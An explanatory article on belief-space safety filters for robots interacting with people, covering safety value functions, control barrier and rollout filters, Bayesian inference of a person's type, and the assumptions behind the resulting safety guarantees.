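# Belief-space safety filters for robots that interact with people

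## How a safety filter separates safety from the task

An automated car approaches a person standing at the edge of the road who may cross. The car must not hit the person, and it must still get its passengers to their destination. Robotics engineers often meet these two demands with a safety filter, a supervisor that sits between the robot's motors and its task controller, which drives toward the destination. The filter passes on the task controller's commands and changes them only when safety requires it.

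A belief-space safety filter is a recent variant that also uses what the robot has learned about the person so far. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with the crossing scene as the running example, and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) added a statistical method for certifying it. Both papers report only simulations. The new filter extends an older one that uses only physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, and modifies its central equation.

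### Monitor, fallback and intervention

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor checks whether the robot could still keep itself and others safe after taking the action that the task controller proposes. The fallback policy is a control rule that aims only for safety. For a car, it might be to brake as hard as possible and then stay stopped. The intervention rule determines what the motors receive when the check fails, which can be the fallback's action or a corrected version of the task controller's.

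Hsu and colleagues prove that these parts are enough to guarantee safety. If the robot starts in a state that passes the check, and the intervention rule never allows an action that fails the check when the fallback's action would pass, the robot stays safe under any task controller. The fallback must remain available, but it may never run.

F-16 fighter jets already use a filter of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the task controller. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

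The system's engineers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Permissiveness, the opposite of conservativeness, is the freedom a filter leaves to the task controller, and it therefore matters for safety as well as for convenience.

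### Which states are safe

Let $x$ be the physical state of the scene. In the crossing example of Hu and colleagues, $x$ consists of five numbers for the car and two for the person. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, which here are those in which the car and person collide. A safety margin $g(x)$ is a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. One possible margin is the distance between the car and person minus the distance at which they touch.

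A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A car that is a distance $s$ from the wall and can brake at a rate $a$ can stop in time from speeds up to $\sqrt{2as}$, and only those states are safe. In general, the safe set consists of the states from which the robot can avoid the failure set whatever the person does within an assumed bound.

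A safe set is controlled-invariant, which means that some control policy can keep the state inside it forever. The filter cannot check infinitely many future moments one by one, but because of this property it only has to check that the next step stays in the set.

To find the largest safe set, the analysis treats the encounter as a game between the robot and the person. The robot's action is $u^e$, the person's is $u^o$, and the state that follows is $f(x, u^e, u^o)$. (The superscripts stand for "ego" and "opponent", the usual terms in this literature; "opponent" implies no hostility.) The encounter's score is the smallest margin $g$ that occurs, and a score of zero or more means no collision. The robot chooses its actions to maximize the score, and the analysis assumes the person chooses theirs to minimize it. Most people don't act this way, but a guarantee that holds against the worst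 choice of actions also holds against every other choice from the same set.

The value of the game follows by working backwards. With no steps left, the score is simply $g(x)$. With one more step to go, it is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the best score the robot can secure from the next state on. Writing $V_k$ for the value at step $k$ of a game that ends at step $H$, this gives

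$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x).$$

A longer game can only lower the value or leave it where it was, since there are more moments at which the margin might be small. As the horizon grows, the values settle, and the step index drops out:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o} V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \Big\}.$$

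This is the discrete-time Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the study of such games in the 1950s. $V$ is the safety value function. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the person's action may depend on the robot's action in the same step. This order is more cautious than the reverse.

Suppose $V(x) \ge 0$. Both terms in the braces must then be at least zero. Because the first is at least zero, no collision is happening now. Because the second is at least zero, the robot has an action after which $V$ is again at least zero, whatever the person does. The same argument applies at every later state, so the robot can avoid collisions forever. If $V(x)$ is negative, the game of some finite length has a negative value, so the person can force a collision within that many steps. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ therefore form the largest set in which a controller can guarantee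 safety.

As an example, suppose the lane is divided into cells and a person stays in cell 0. The car is $n$ cells away, moves $v$ cells per step, and can change $v$ by one before each step. The margin is the number of empty cells between them, $n-1$. At $n=5$ and $v=3$, the margin is 4. If the car brakes, it moves two cells, then one, then stops with one empty cell left, so braking has a value of 1. If it holds its speed, it moves to $n=2$ and then hits the person even if it brakes fully. Holding has a value of $-2$, and speeding up is worse. The equation gives $V = \min\{4, 1\} = 1$. The state is safe only because the car can still brake, and a filter would block the other two choices.

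For real robots, the obstacle is computing $V$. The standard method stores $V$ on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, and the crossing scene has seven even before a belief is added. Larger problems need approximations, usually neural networks, and the guarantee does not carry over to them.

### Three ways to intervene

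The simplest filter switches between the task controller's action and a fallback, which is the action that maximises $V$. It predicts the worst next state that the task controller's action could lead to. If $V$ is still at or above zero there, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback. No filter with the same guarantee could interfere less, because this one blocks only actions that could take the robot out of the largest safe set. However, switching can make the robot's motion jerky. A task controller that keeps pushing against the boundary is repeatedly overridden and released, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues note the wear on actuators and the discomfort of passengers in a car that intervenes only by full braking. One remedy is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until some release condition holds. The F-16 system does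 this, continuing its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

A control barrier function starts to act earlier and more gently. The designer supplies a function $h(x)$ that is at or above zero on some safe set, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose $h$ is measured in metres and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second. At $h=10$ the robot may use up its margin at up to 5 metres per second, at $h=2$ at up to 1 metre per second, and at $h=0$ not at all. Among the actions that satisfy this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the task controller's action. For many robots, this is an optimisation problem small enough to solve at every control step. The robot slows gradually, whereas a switching filter would make it brake hard.

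Finding $h$ is the hard part. It has to allow for the limits of the motors and brakes so that some action always satisfies the inequality, and no general recipe produces such functions for complicated robots. A hand-made $h$ usually gives a smaller safe set than the largest one possible. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation that uses filters of this type, points out that how often the filter intervenes also depends on how the designer sets up the barrier. A large $\gamma$ lets the robot come close before the filter intervenes, while a small one makes it brake from far away. When $V$ is smooth enough, it can itself serve as $h$, which combines the largest safe set with gentle intervention.

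Rollout filters, also known as backup filters, don't need a precomputed value function. At each step, the filter simulates what would happen if the robot took the task controller's action once and then switched to the fallback. If the simulated robot reaches a known safe resting state, such as standing still in a free area, without passing through the failure set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and the previous step's simulation has already shown that it can bring the robot safely to rest from its current state. The method needs little enough computation to run on high-dimensional robots, but how permissive the filter is depends heavily on the quality of the fallback.

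*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that filters with the same fallback can perform very differently. It simulates a robot in a narrow hallway with a safe pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and started again from the same end after each pass. The fallback for all three filters was to drive to the pocket and wait. Model predictive shielding, the method just described, did not intervene on 55.3% of steps, compared with 28.8% for a barrier-function version. With both, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. The third filter, gatekeeper, also tests whether the task controller could safely run for longer, here up to ten seconds, before the fallback takes over. It did not intervene on 87.5% of steps, and the robot waited out one pass of the obstacle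 and then drove to the goal.

The first two filters judged each moment by whether the robot could retreat right away, although continuing and stopping later would also have been safe. But certifying safety over ten seconds requires predicting the obstacle's motion for all ten. Kim and colleagues list the predictive model's accuracy as a limit of all three methods, and a person's motion is harder to predict than that of a block moving down a hallway.

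### What the separation buys

The Isaacs equation depends on the dynamics $f$, the margin $g$ and the two sets of available actions, but not on the robot's destination, its route or its passengers' comfort. An engineer can therefore analyse safety once and put any task controller behind the filter, even a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the safety analysis gets no harder as the task controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after a software update. They add that, even with a filter, engineers still need some confidence in the task controller itself.

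A designer can also leave safety out of the task controller altogether. *FAITH* (2026) trains robots by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and includes no safety term in the task policy's reward. A separately trained filter corrects the policy's actions both in training and in use.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot that learns behind a safety filter need not end up with a worse policy than one that takes safety into account from the start. If the filter is perfect, meaning that it overrides only actions that could take the robot out of the largest safe set, the best policy learned behind it earns the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. The same filter works for any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

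Perfect filters aren't feasible for most robots, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. On two driving tasks with a simulated wheeled robot, a rollout filter allowed no violations in any of five training runs per task, and the final policies performed at least as well as those of the comparison methods. A filter based on a learned approximation of $V$ allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. The proof concerns the end of training, so repeated overrides can still reduce performance in practice.

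### The bound on the person, and the robot that never moves

Even with safety separated from the task, the designer still has to specify which actions the person might take, the set over which the equation's inner minimum runs. The designer can measure a car's dynamics on a test track and define the failure set by deciding what counts as harm. The person's actions have physical limits on speed and acceleration, but people rarely reach those limits. If the person acts outside the assumed set, $V(x) \ge 0$ does not guarantee safety.

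In the crossing scene, Hu and colleagues let a pedestrian move at up to about 2 metres per second and a Segway rider at up to about 8. Someone four metres from the car's path reaches it in two seconds at the lower speed and half a second at the higher one. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in two seconds and 5 metres in half a second. So if the car needs 12 metres to clear the crossing point, it can safely go ahead of the pedestrian but must yield to the rider, and a filter that guards against both has to yield every time.

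The same choice comes up in factories. The ISO 10218 standard allows robot arms to share a workspace with people if the arm slows down as they come near, and the classical way to compute the speed limit assumes that the person walks toward the arm at constant speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, set that speed to 1.6 metres per second and ran a pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds. The arm completed 41 laps, averaging 15% of its normal pace. With a filter that used the person's measured acceleration, it completed 789 laps, averaging 81%.

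The better model of the person accounts for only part of that gain, because the second controller could also swerve from its path, and it missed about 7% of its waypoints. Its safety margin was also smaller. In a test with a real arm and live tracking, the person sometimes approached so fast that the separation fell below the required minimum while the arm was still moving toward them.

The extreme choice is to assume that the person might take any action. In the lane of cells, the person stands at the kerb beside cell 0 and could step into it at any moment. The car has stopped in cell 1 and has to enter cell 0 to get past. The inner minimum is then reached when the person steps into the same cell, so every forward action has a negative value and only staying put passes the check. One step later the person is still at the kerb, so the state is unchanged and the car must again stay put. Approaching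 faster would not have helped, because the car would still have had to cross cell 0 during some step. The car stays stopped for as long as the person stands there, and if the person is waiting for the car to go first, neither ever moves.

The car stops because of the filter's assumptions. The value function is exact, and the filter is the most permissive one possible under those assumptions. If the person were far enough back to need three steps to reach the lane, a car that can get past in two would be allowed to go.

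Roboticists know this as the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the original 2010 definition, in which, above some level of complexity, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe". Each additional person makes the problem worse by blocking some of the robot's options. According to *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for steering robots through crowds, the robot freezes when the gaps between neighbouring pedestrians are smaller than the clearance it has to keep. Early self-driving prototypes had a similar problem. According to Hsu and colleagues, some took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

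Robots can become over-cautious well before they stop completely. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another study robots froze only at 0.55 and above. They attribute this to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even perfect prediction of each person's path leaves the robot stuck if its model leaves out cooperation. The Isaacs equation with an unrestricted person is an extreme case of such a model, since the person in it never gives way if refusing to would cause harm.

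Worst-case assumptions sometimes only slow a robot down rather than stopping it. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated crossings with a simplified car and person. A policy that guarded against both pedestrian and Segway speeds throughout had no failures and took 6.27 seconds on average. One that relied on the robot's current best guess about the person took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of the trials. Their own policy, which stops guarding against Segway speeds while the robot's belief gives a Segway low probability, took 4.73 seconds and also had no failures, provided that the simulated person behaved as the policy assumed.

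## From watching a person to a bound on what they may do next

The policy that stopped guarding against Segway speeds had to determine when a Segway had become unlikely and which speeds it could then ignore. The designer of a belief-space safety filter lists the kinds of person the robot might meet, and the robot updates a probability for each as it watches the person move. The filter then applies a threshold to these probabilities to determine which of the person's possible actions to guard against.

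### Types and beliefs

Hu and colleagues call each entry on the list a type, written $\theta$. A type represents a hidden characteristic of the person, which the robot can only infer from behaviour. The designer gives each type a control set $\mathcal{U}^o_\theta(x)$, the set of actions that a person of that type might take from state $x$. The belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot assigns to type $\theta$, and the beliefs over all types sum to one.

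Goals are often points on a map. In the full version of the crossing scene, the person may be heading for any of nine points along the edges of the road, and the control set for each point is a box of velocities around the velocity that leads there. But a goal can also be something other than a place. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking task in which the goal is the dish the person has in mind. People can do the steps for the same dish in different orders, so the robot stores several strategies for each dish and averages over them to estimate how likely an action is.

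Each kind of road user is represented by a set of velocity limits. In the crossing direction, a pedestrian's velocity lies between −2 and 2 metres per second and a Segway rider's between −8 and 0, so the rider can move faster but cannot turn back. Along the road, both can move at up to 0.75 metres per second.

Preferences become weights in the person's value function, a formula that scores each action by how well it serves what the person wants. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, model a driver whom an automated car wants to overtake. Their value function is

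$$Q_\theta = \theta\, Q_{\text{left}} + (1-\theta)\, Q_{\text{right}}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1,$$

where $Q_{\text{left}}$ rewards cruising in the left lane and $Q_{\text{right}}$ cruising in the right one. A driver with $\theta = 1$ cares only about the left lane. Since $\theta$ can take any value in between, the robot tracks its belief on a grid of values.

Willingness to cooperate is harder to encode, because it concerns how the person responds to the robot. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) distinguishes cooperative drivers, who also try to achieve the robot's objective, from uncooperative drivers, who do not. A separate response mode describes what the driver expects of the robot. A "wishful" driver expects the robot to do whatever suits the driver best, and a "protected" driver prepares for the worst. A "Nash" driver expects the robot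 to follow an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. An "oblivious" driver ignores the robot.

Hu mentions willingness to cooperate as a possible type, but the BeliefSF benchmark tests only kind and goal. Its state has 18 numbers, of which seven are physical, two are beliefs about the person's kind and nine are beliefs about the goal. Adding preferences or cooperation would require more numbers and also a specification of which actions each type rules out. The filter depends on these exclusions, and the models in the two previous paragraphs don't supply them because they give every available action some probability. For a cooperative driver, for example, the designer would have to decide whether to exclude speeding up to close a gap.

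### Updating the belief

After each step, the robot observes the person's action $u^o_t$ and updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(u^o_t \mid x_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u^o_t \mid x_t, \theta')\; b_t(\theta')}.$$

The likelihood factor $P(u^o_t \mid x_t, \theta)$ is the probability that a person of type $\theta$ would take the observed action. The filter's belief shifts toward the types that made the action more probable. In the crossing scene, the likelihood is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the middle of the type's control set, and the designer fixes its spread beforehand. The filter can also take its belief from other sources, such as a neural network that predicts trajectories.

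An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take only the speed $v$ in the crossing direction, with the two ranges above. The pedestrian's Gaussian then has its mean at 0 and the rider's at −4. Let both have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. It is easiest to follow the log-odds, the logarithm of the pedestrian's probability divided by the rider's. Each observation changes them by

$$\ln\frac{P(v \mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(v \mid \text{rider})} = \frac{(v+4)^2 - v^2}{2\cdot 2^2} = v + 2.$$

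Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and twice observes a speed of −1. Each observation adds 1 to the log-odds, and the rider's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and then to 0.12.

Observing a speed of −2 doesn't change the robot's belief, because −2 is equally far from both means. If the person keeps to that speed, the belief stays at 50/50 however long the robot watches. Ghose and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the kitchen, where pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter.

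The safety of a plan can depend on how long the robot needs to learn a person's type. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, simulated an automated car turning left across the path of a driver who might go straight or turn. The car prepared for both possibilities until a set moment, then committed to one. With an even prior, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres (a negative gap means a collision) when a rule of thumb set that moment about a third of a second ahead. The gap averaged 0.55 metres when the car instead waited for the longest time that learning could take under the model.

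In the invented example, a speed of 0 adds 2 to the log-odds, so a single glimpse of someone standing still cuts the probability that they are a rider from 0.5 to 0.12. This is a weakness, because riders do wait at kerbs and 0 is in their control set. The Gaussian makes standing still improbable for a rider only because its centre is at −4. Hu and colleagues note that the update need not take account of the control sets. A designer can therefore get the sets right and still choose a likelihood that gives the robot a wrong belief.

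### Noisily rational people

A Gaussian around the middle of a speed range says nothing about why a person moves. Much of the work on predicting people uses a model from cognitive science in which the person is "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose good actions for their goal but sometimes choose worse ones. If $Q(x,u;\theta)$ is the value of action $u$ to a person of type $\theta$, the model gives it the probability

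$$P(u \mid x;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$, all actions are equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks the best one.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a small quadcopter flying through a room where someone is walking. The value of the person's step is the negative of the total of its length and the distance then left to their goal, so detours have lower values. If the goal is 5 metres away, a one-metre step towards it has a value of −5, and a one-metre step to the side about −6.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the direct step is only 6% more likely than the sideways one. At $\beta = 10$, it is about 59,000 times as likely.

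Hu and Fisac replace the noisily rational model with a Gaussian centred on the person's best action. The Gaussian is narrow where the value falls off steeply and wide where several actions are almost as good. In the crossing scene, the designer instead sets the centre and spread directly.

### When no type fits

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with one another, so its result does not show when all of them are wrong. In the invented example, suppose a cyclist crosses in the opposite direction at +6 metres per second, which neither a pedestrian nor a rider could do. The log-odds rise by 8, and the robot assigns a probability above 99.9% to the pedestrian type.

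Fisac and colleagues deal with this by reinterpreting $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, regardless of how rational the person actually is. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it with Bayes' rule, together with the belief over goals if there are several. While the person walks straight to a known goal, the belief shifts toward high values of $\beta$ and the predicted positions stay in a narrow band. If the person does something that makes little sense for any known goal, the belief shifts toward low values, which fit that behavior better. The predicted positions then spread out in all directions, and the robot keeps further away.

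To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, the walkers went around a coffee spill that the robot had no information about. The robot that inferred $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its target sooner than robots with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10, which both came closer to the person. In another setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three robots kept similar distances, and the one that inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the walkers could not react to the quadcopter, which matches the method's assumption that people do not react.

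The original method was slow because it tracked every position the person might occupy. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, replace the full calculation with many simulated walkers. Each walker has a goal and a value of $\beta$ sampled from the current belief, and takes random steps according to the noisily rational model. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, which makes prediction about 300 times faster than on an ordinary processor. At 125 predictions per second, a real robot could steer among several people.

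BeliefSF has no counterpart to a low $\beta$ in its crossing scene, because its list of types doesn't include one for people who fit none of the others.

### The inferred control bound

The Isaacs equation needs a set of actions to guard against, so the robot has to turn its probabilities into one.

One way to bound a person's next action is to exclude unlikely actions. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) average each action's probability over all types, weighted by belief, and keep the actions above a threshold. They then treat the remaining actions as equally possible, so an error in the probabilities affects the bound only if it moves an action across the threshold.

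*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) puts such a cut-off into a safety filter for cars. The robot infers whether the other driver leads or follows, along with its confidence $\beta$ in that model. It discards manoeuvres with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the range of accelerations and turning rates in the rest. In a simulated roundabout with drivers who fitted the model, the filter intervened about a fifth as often as a worst-case filter, with no collisions. With a distracted driver who did not fit the model, $\beta$ fell, the range widened, and the filter intervened almost as often as the worst-case one, again with no collisions. A version without $\beta$ relied on the model throughout and collided in 25% of its encounters with the distracted driver. Each test had only 20 encounters,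 but the difference shows how important it is for the robot to detect when the model fits badly.

BeliefSF applies the cut-off to types. The designer chooses a belief threshold $\epsilon_\theta$, and the filter guards against every action open to any type whose belief is at or above it:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon_\theta} \mathcal{U}^o_\theta(x).$$

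This set is the inferred control bound. It depends on the information state $z$, which combines the physical state $x$ and the belief $b$. A type above the threshold contributes its whole control set, including its most extreme actions. A cut-off on types therefore keeps top speed in the bound while a Segway rider is still quite likely, whereas a cut-off on actions might discard it because top speed is improbable even for a rider.

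With a threshold of 0.2, the invented example continues as follows. In the last step, the person suddenly moves at −8 metres per second.

| Observed speed (m/s) | Log-odds of pedestrian over rider | Belief in rider | Speeds guarded against next (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0.50 | −8 to 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | −8 to 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.12 | −2 to 2 |
| −8 | −4 | 0.98 | −8 to 0 |

If the threshold is zero, every type passes, and the filter is fully worst-case, guarding against all types regardless of what the robot has seen. Raising the threshold makes the filter more permissive, but setting it too high can exclude every type. The most likely of $n$ types always has a belief of at least $1/n$, so using the same threshold for every type always keeps at least one if that threshold is no higher than $1/n$. Hu and colleagues use 0.05 for the nine goals, while Hu uses 0.2 for the two kinds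 of road user. A threshold of 0.2 would discard all nine goals at the start, because an even prior gives each one a belief of 0.11.

The threshold reflects how much the designer trusts the robot's inference. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing the inference on a large dataset.

A discarded type can return, because the robot keeps updating its probability and puts the type's actions back into the bound once that probability reaches the threshold. The only exception is a type with a probability of exactly zero, which stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever likelihood it is multiplied by. In one simulated run, Hu and colleagues gave a probability of 0.92 to the goal of not crossing the road and 0.01 to each of the other eight goals, which were all below the threshold. As the person began to move, a goal on the far side of the road gained probability, and the filter started guarding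 against it. Some earlier planners, by contrast, discard unlikely types permanently.

### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee of a belief-space filter depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the person's next action always lies in the inferred control bound:

$$u^o_t \in \widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z_t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Whatever the person does next, the robot must already have assigned enough probability to some type that could do it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts out nearly certain that people do not cross highways. By the time someone does cross, the robot should have seen enough signs of their intention to take the possibility seriously.

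The hypothesis can hold even if the robot misidentifies the person. A Segway rider who never exceeds 2 metres per second satisfies it even if the robot is sure they are a pedestrian, because a pedestrian could make all the same movements. The hypothesis fails when a person does something that only a discarded type could do, which can happen however unlikely the robot considers that type.

The last row of the table shows such a case. Before that step, the filter guarded against speeds from −2 to 2. The person then moved at −8, and the belief that the person was a rider jumped to 0.98 only after that move. If the car had used the narrower bound to start crossing ahead of a supposed pedestrian, it might by then have been unable to stop or get past in time.

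Even if the robot's probabilities in this example are accurate, a belief of 0.12 means that about one in eight people who have moved like this are riders. When the filter discards the rider, it relies on the robot recognizing those riders before they move faster than a pedestrian can. Whether it does depends on how people speed up and how often the robot observes them, and the threshold doesn't depend on either. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep the rider in the bound only until the next observation at −1, which reduces the belief to 0.05.

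A long period of watching can make the delay worse. Suppose the robot observes the person ten times a second and sees a speed of −1 for two seconds, so that the log-odds reach 20. Each later observation of −8 lowers them by only 6, so the rider's probability stays below the threshold of 0.2 for three observations and rises back above it on the fourth, when the person has covered 3.2 metres. The update treats every observation as independent evidence, although a person's speed is largely the same as it was a tenth of a second before.

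One remedy is to give old evidence less weight over time. Fisac and colleagues even out the belief over $\beta$ slightly between observations, and Hu, Nakamura and Fisac include a chance that the driver's preference changes. In the invented example, if the robot allows a 5% chance of a change of type before each observation, its belief in the rider is always at least 0.05 before it updates. A single observation at −8 then raises that belief to about 0.95. Allowing for change makes more sense for goals and preferences, which people do change, than for the kind of road user. It also shortens only the delay after the surprising action. The filter still does not guard against the action itself.

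Hu acknowledges that the hypothesis may be too strong in practice, because the inference can lag, or the designer can choose the control sets or threshold badly. In the simplified crossings, the filter's failure rate rose from zero to 3.3% when the simulated person could also use the actions of types assigned a belief as low as 0.05, below the threshold of 0.2.

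## The safety game over positions and beliefs

The inferred control bound covers only the person's next action, but a safety value function covers many future steps. By those later steps, the robot will have observed the person for longer and may be guarding against a different set of actions. The designer therefore has to choose what the analysis assumes about the robot's future belief. The simplest assumption is that the belief stays as it is now. A belief-space safety filter instead computes how each action available to the person would change the belief, and solves the safety game over positions and beliefs together.

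### Holding the belief fixed

Hu and colleagues compare their method with three policies that keep the belief fixed while they look ahead. All three use the Isaacs equation on the physical state and differ only in which actions they allow the person.

The most optimistic policy treats the most probable type as the true one, so with a belief of 0.51 in the pedestrian, it ignores the rider. It updates its choice of type at every step, but may respond to new evidence too late. Let $V_{\text{ped}}$ be the value function computed against pedestrians and $V_{\text{seg}}$ the one computed against Segway riders. While the car acts on $V_{\text{ped}}$, it keeps $V_{\text{ped}}(x)$ at or above zero, but $V_{\text{seg}}(x)$ can become negative. If the rider then becomes the more probable type, the car switches to $V_{\text{seg}}$ when its value may already be negative, for example because the car can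 no longer stop in time. Safety filters that adjust their bound to a person's observed behaviour have the same problem. According to Hsu and colleagues, they usually cannot guarantee safety for all future time unless the designer adds assumptions about people.

The contingency policy drops every type for which the robot's belief is below the threshold and guards against the rest. Hu and colleagues point out that it never restores a dropped type. In the simulated run where the robot started 92% sure that the person would not cross, this policy dropped the other eight goals at the start, and the car later hit the person.

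The worst-case policy guards against all types at every step, whatever the robot has seen. Hu and colleagues note that this policy is equivalent to the best possible control barrier function, so no barrier function that uses the same physical state and the same bound would be more permissive.

An analysis that holds the belief fixed can be too bold if a dropped type could become probable again before the danger has passed, or too cautious if a type still in the bound would soon drop out. As an example of too much caution, suppose the car approaches someone at the kerb and its belief is split equally between a pedestrian and a rider. With a fixed bound, the analysis has to allow for a person who stands still for two seconds and then sets off at 8 metres per second just as the car arrives. But in the invented example of the previous section, a single observation of standing still cuts the belief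 in the rider to 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter would stop guarding against that dash long before it came.

Some planners account for future learning by assuming a time at which the uncertainty will be resolved. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) considers a car approaching a jaywalker who may go left or right. The car makes a plan for each case, and the plans must share the same actions until a "branching time", when the planner assumes the car will know the jaywalker's goal. If the branching time is now, the car has to guess which plan to follow, and if both goals are equally likely, it is on a collision course half the time. If the branching time is the end of the planning horizon, one plan has to suit both cases, so the car brakes hard because the jaywalker might block either side of the road. With a branching time in between,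 the car eases forward while keeping a safe way to continue in either case.

The result depends on choosing the branching time well. *RACP* (2024) compared several fixed branching times with a planner that knew the other road user's true intention, in an overtaking scene and at a T-junction. Branching times near the middle of the horizon came closest to that planner. Earlier times made the car less cautious but increased the risk, and later times made it more cautious than necessary.

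Peters and colleagues keep the belief fixed until the branching time and then let it jump to certainty, a simplification they chose because games that track the belief exactly are generally intractable. The jaywalker in their model pursues a personal goal and does not try to cause a collision, so the plan has no worst-case guarantee.

### How fast a belief can change

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues took a first step towards replacing the assumed date with a calculation. They combined the person's position and the robot's belief into one state, and treated the person's movement as the input that drives both. Each movement changes the position and, through Bayes' rule, the belief. The new belief then determines which movements are probable enough to consider next. Apart from an optional term for people who change their minds, the belief changes at the rate

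$$\dot b(\theta) = \gamma\,\big(b^{+}(\theta) - b(\theta)\big),$$

where $b^{+}$ is the belief after a Bayesian update and $\gamma$ is how often the robot observes the person.

The program starts from the current position and belief and computes all the combinations of the two that could occur up to some later time, called the belief-augmented forward reachable set. The robot's planner then ignores the beliefs in the set and avoids all the positions.

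In one test, the robot's model contained two goals, but the person walked straight between them towards a third. A standard Bayesian predictor assigned too little probability to the space between the two goals, and the simulated robot collided with the person. The reachable set included that space because walking straight ahead was likely enough under either goal, so the robot using it passed safely. A test with a real person and a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, confirmed the result.

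The same calculation shows how long learning can take. Bansal and colleagues started a robot with a 90% belief that a person was wandering at random and calculated how long it could take to reach a 90% belief that the person was walking straight. The time ranged from 3.2 seconds for a person who walked exactly straight to 11.2 seconds for one who walked 15 degrees off that line, the largest deviation the analysis allowed.

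Bajcsy and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 to any algorithm that updates its estimate step by step. Let $\ell(z)$ be the distance between the robot's current estimate and the one it ought to reach, which is zero or negative once the two are close enough. For a person who delays the robot's learning as long as possible, the recursion is

$$V^{t}(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{u} V^{t+1}\big(f(z,u)\big)\Big\},$$

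and for one who helps it along, the inner maximum becomes a minimum. This has nearly the same form as the safety game, with an estimate to reach where the safety game has a collision to avoid. The time at which $V$ first reaches zero is the time the robot needs to learn.

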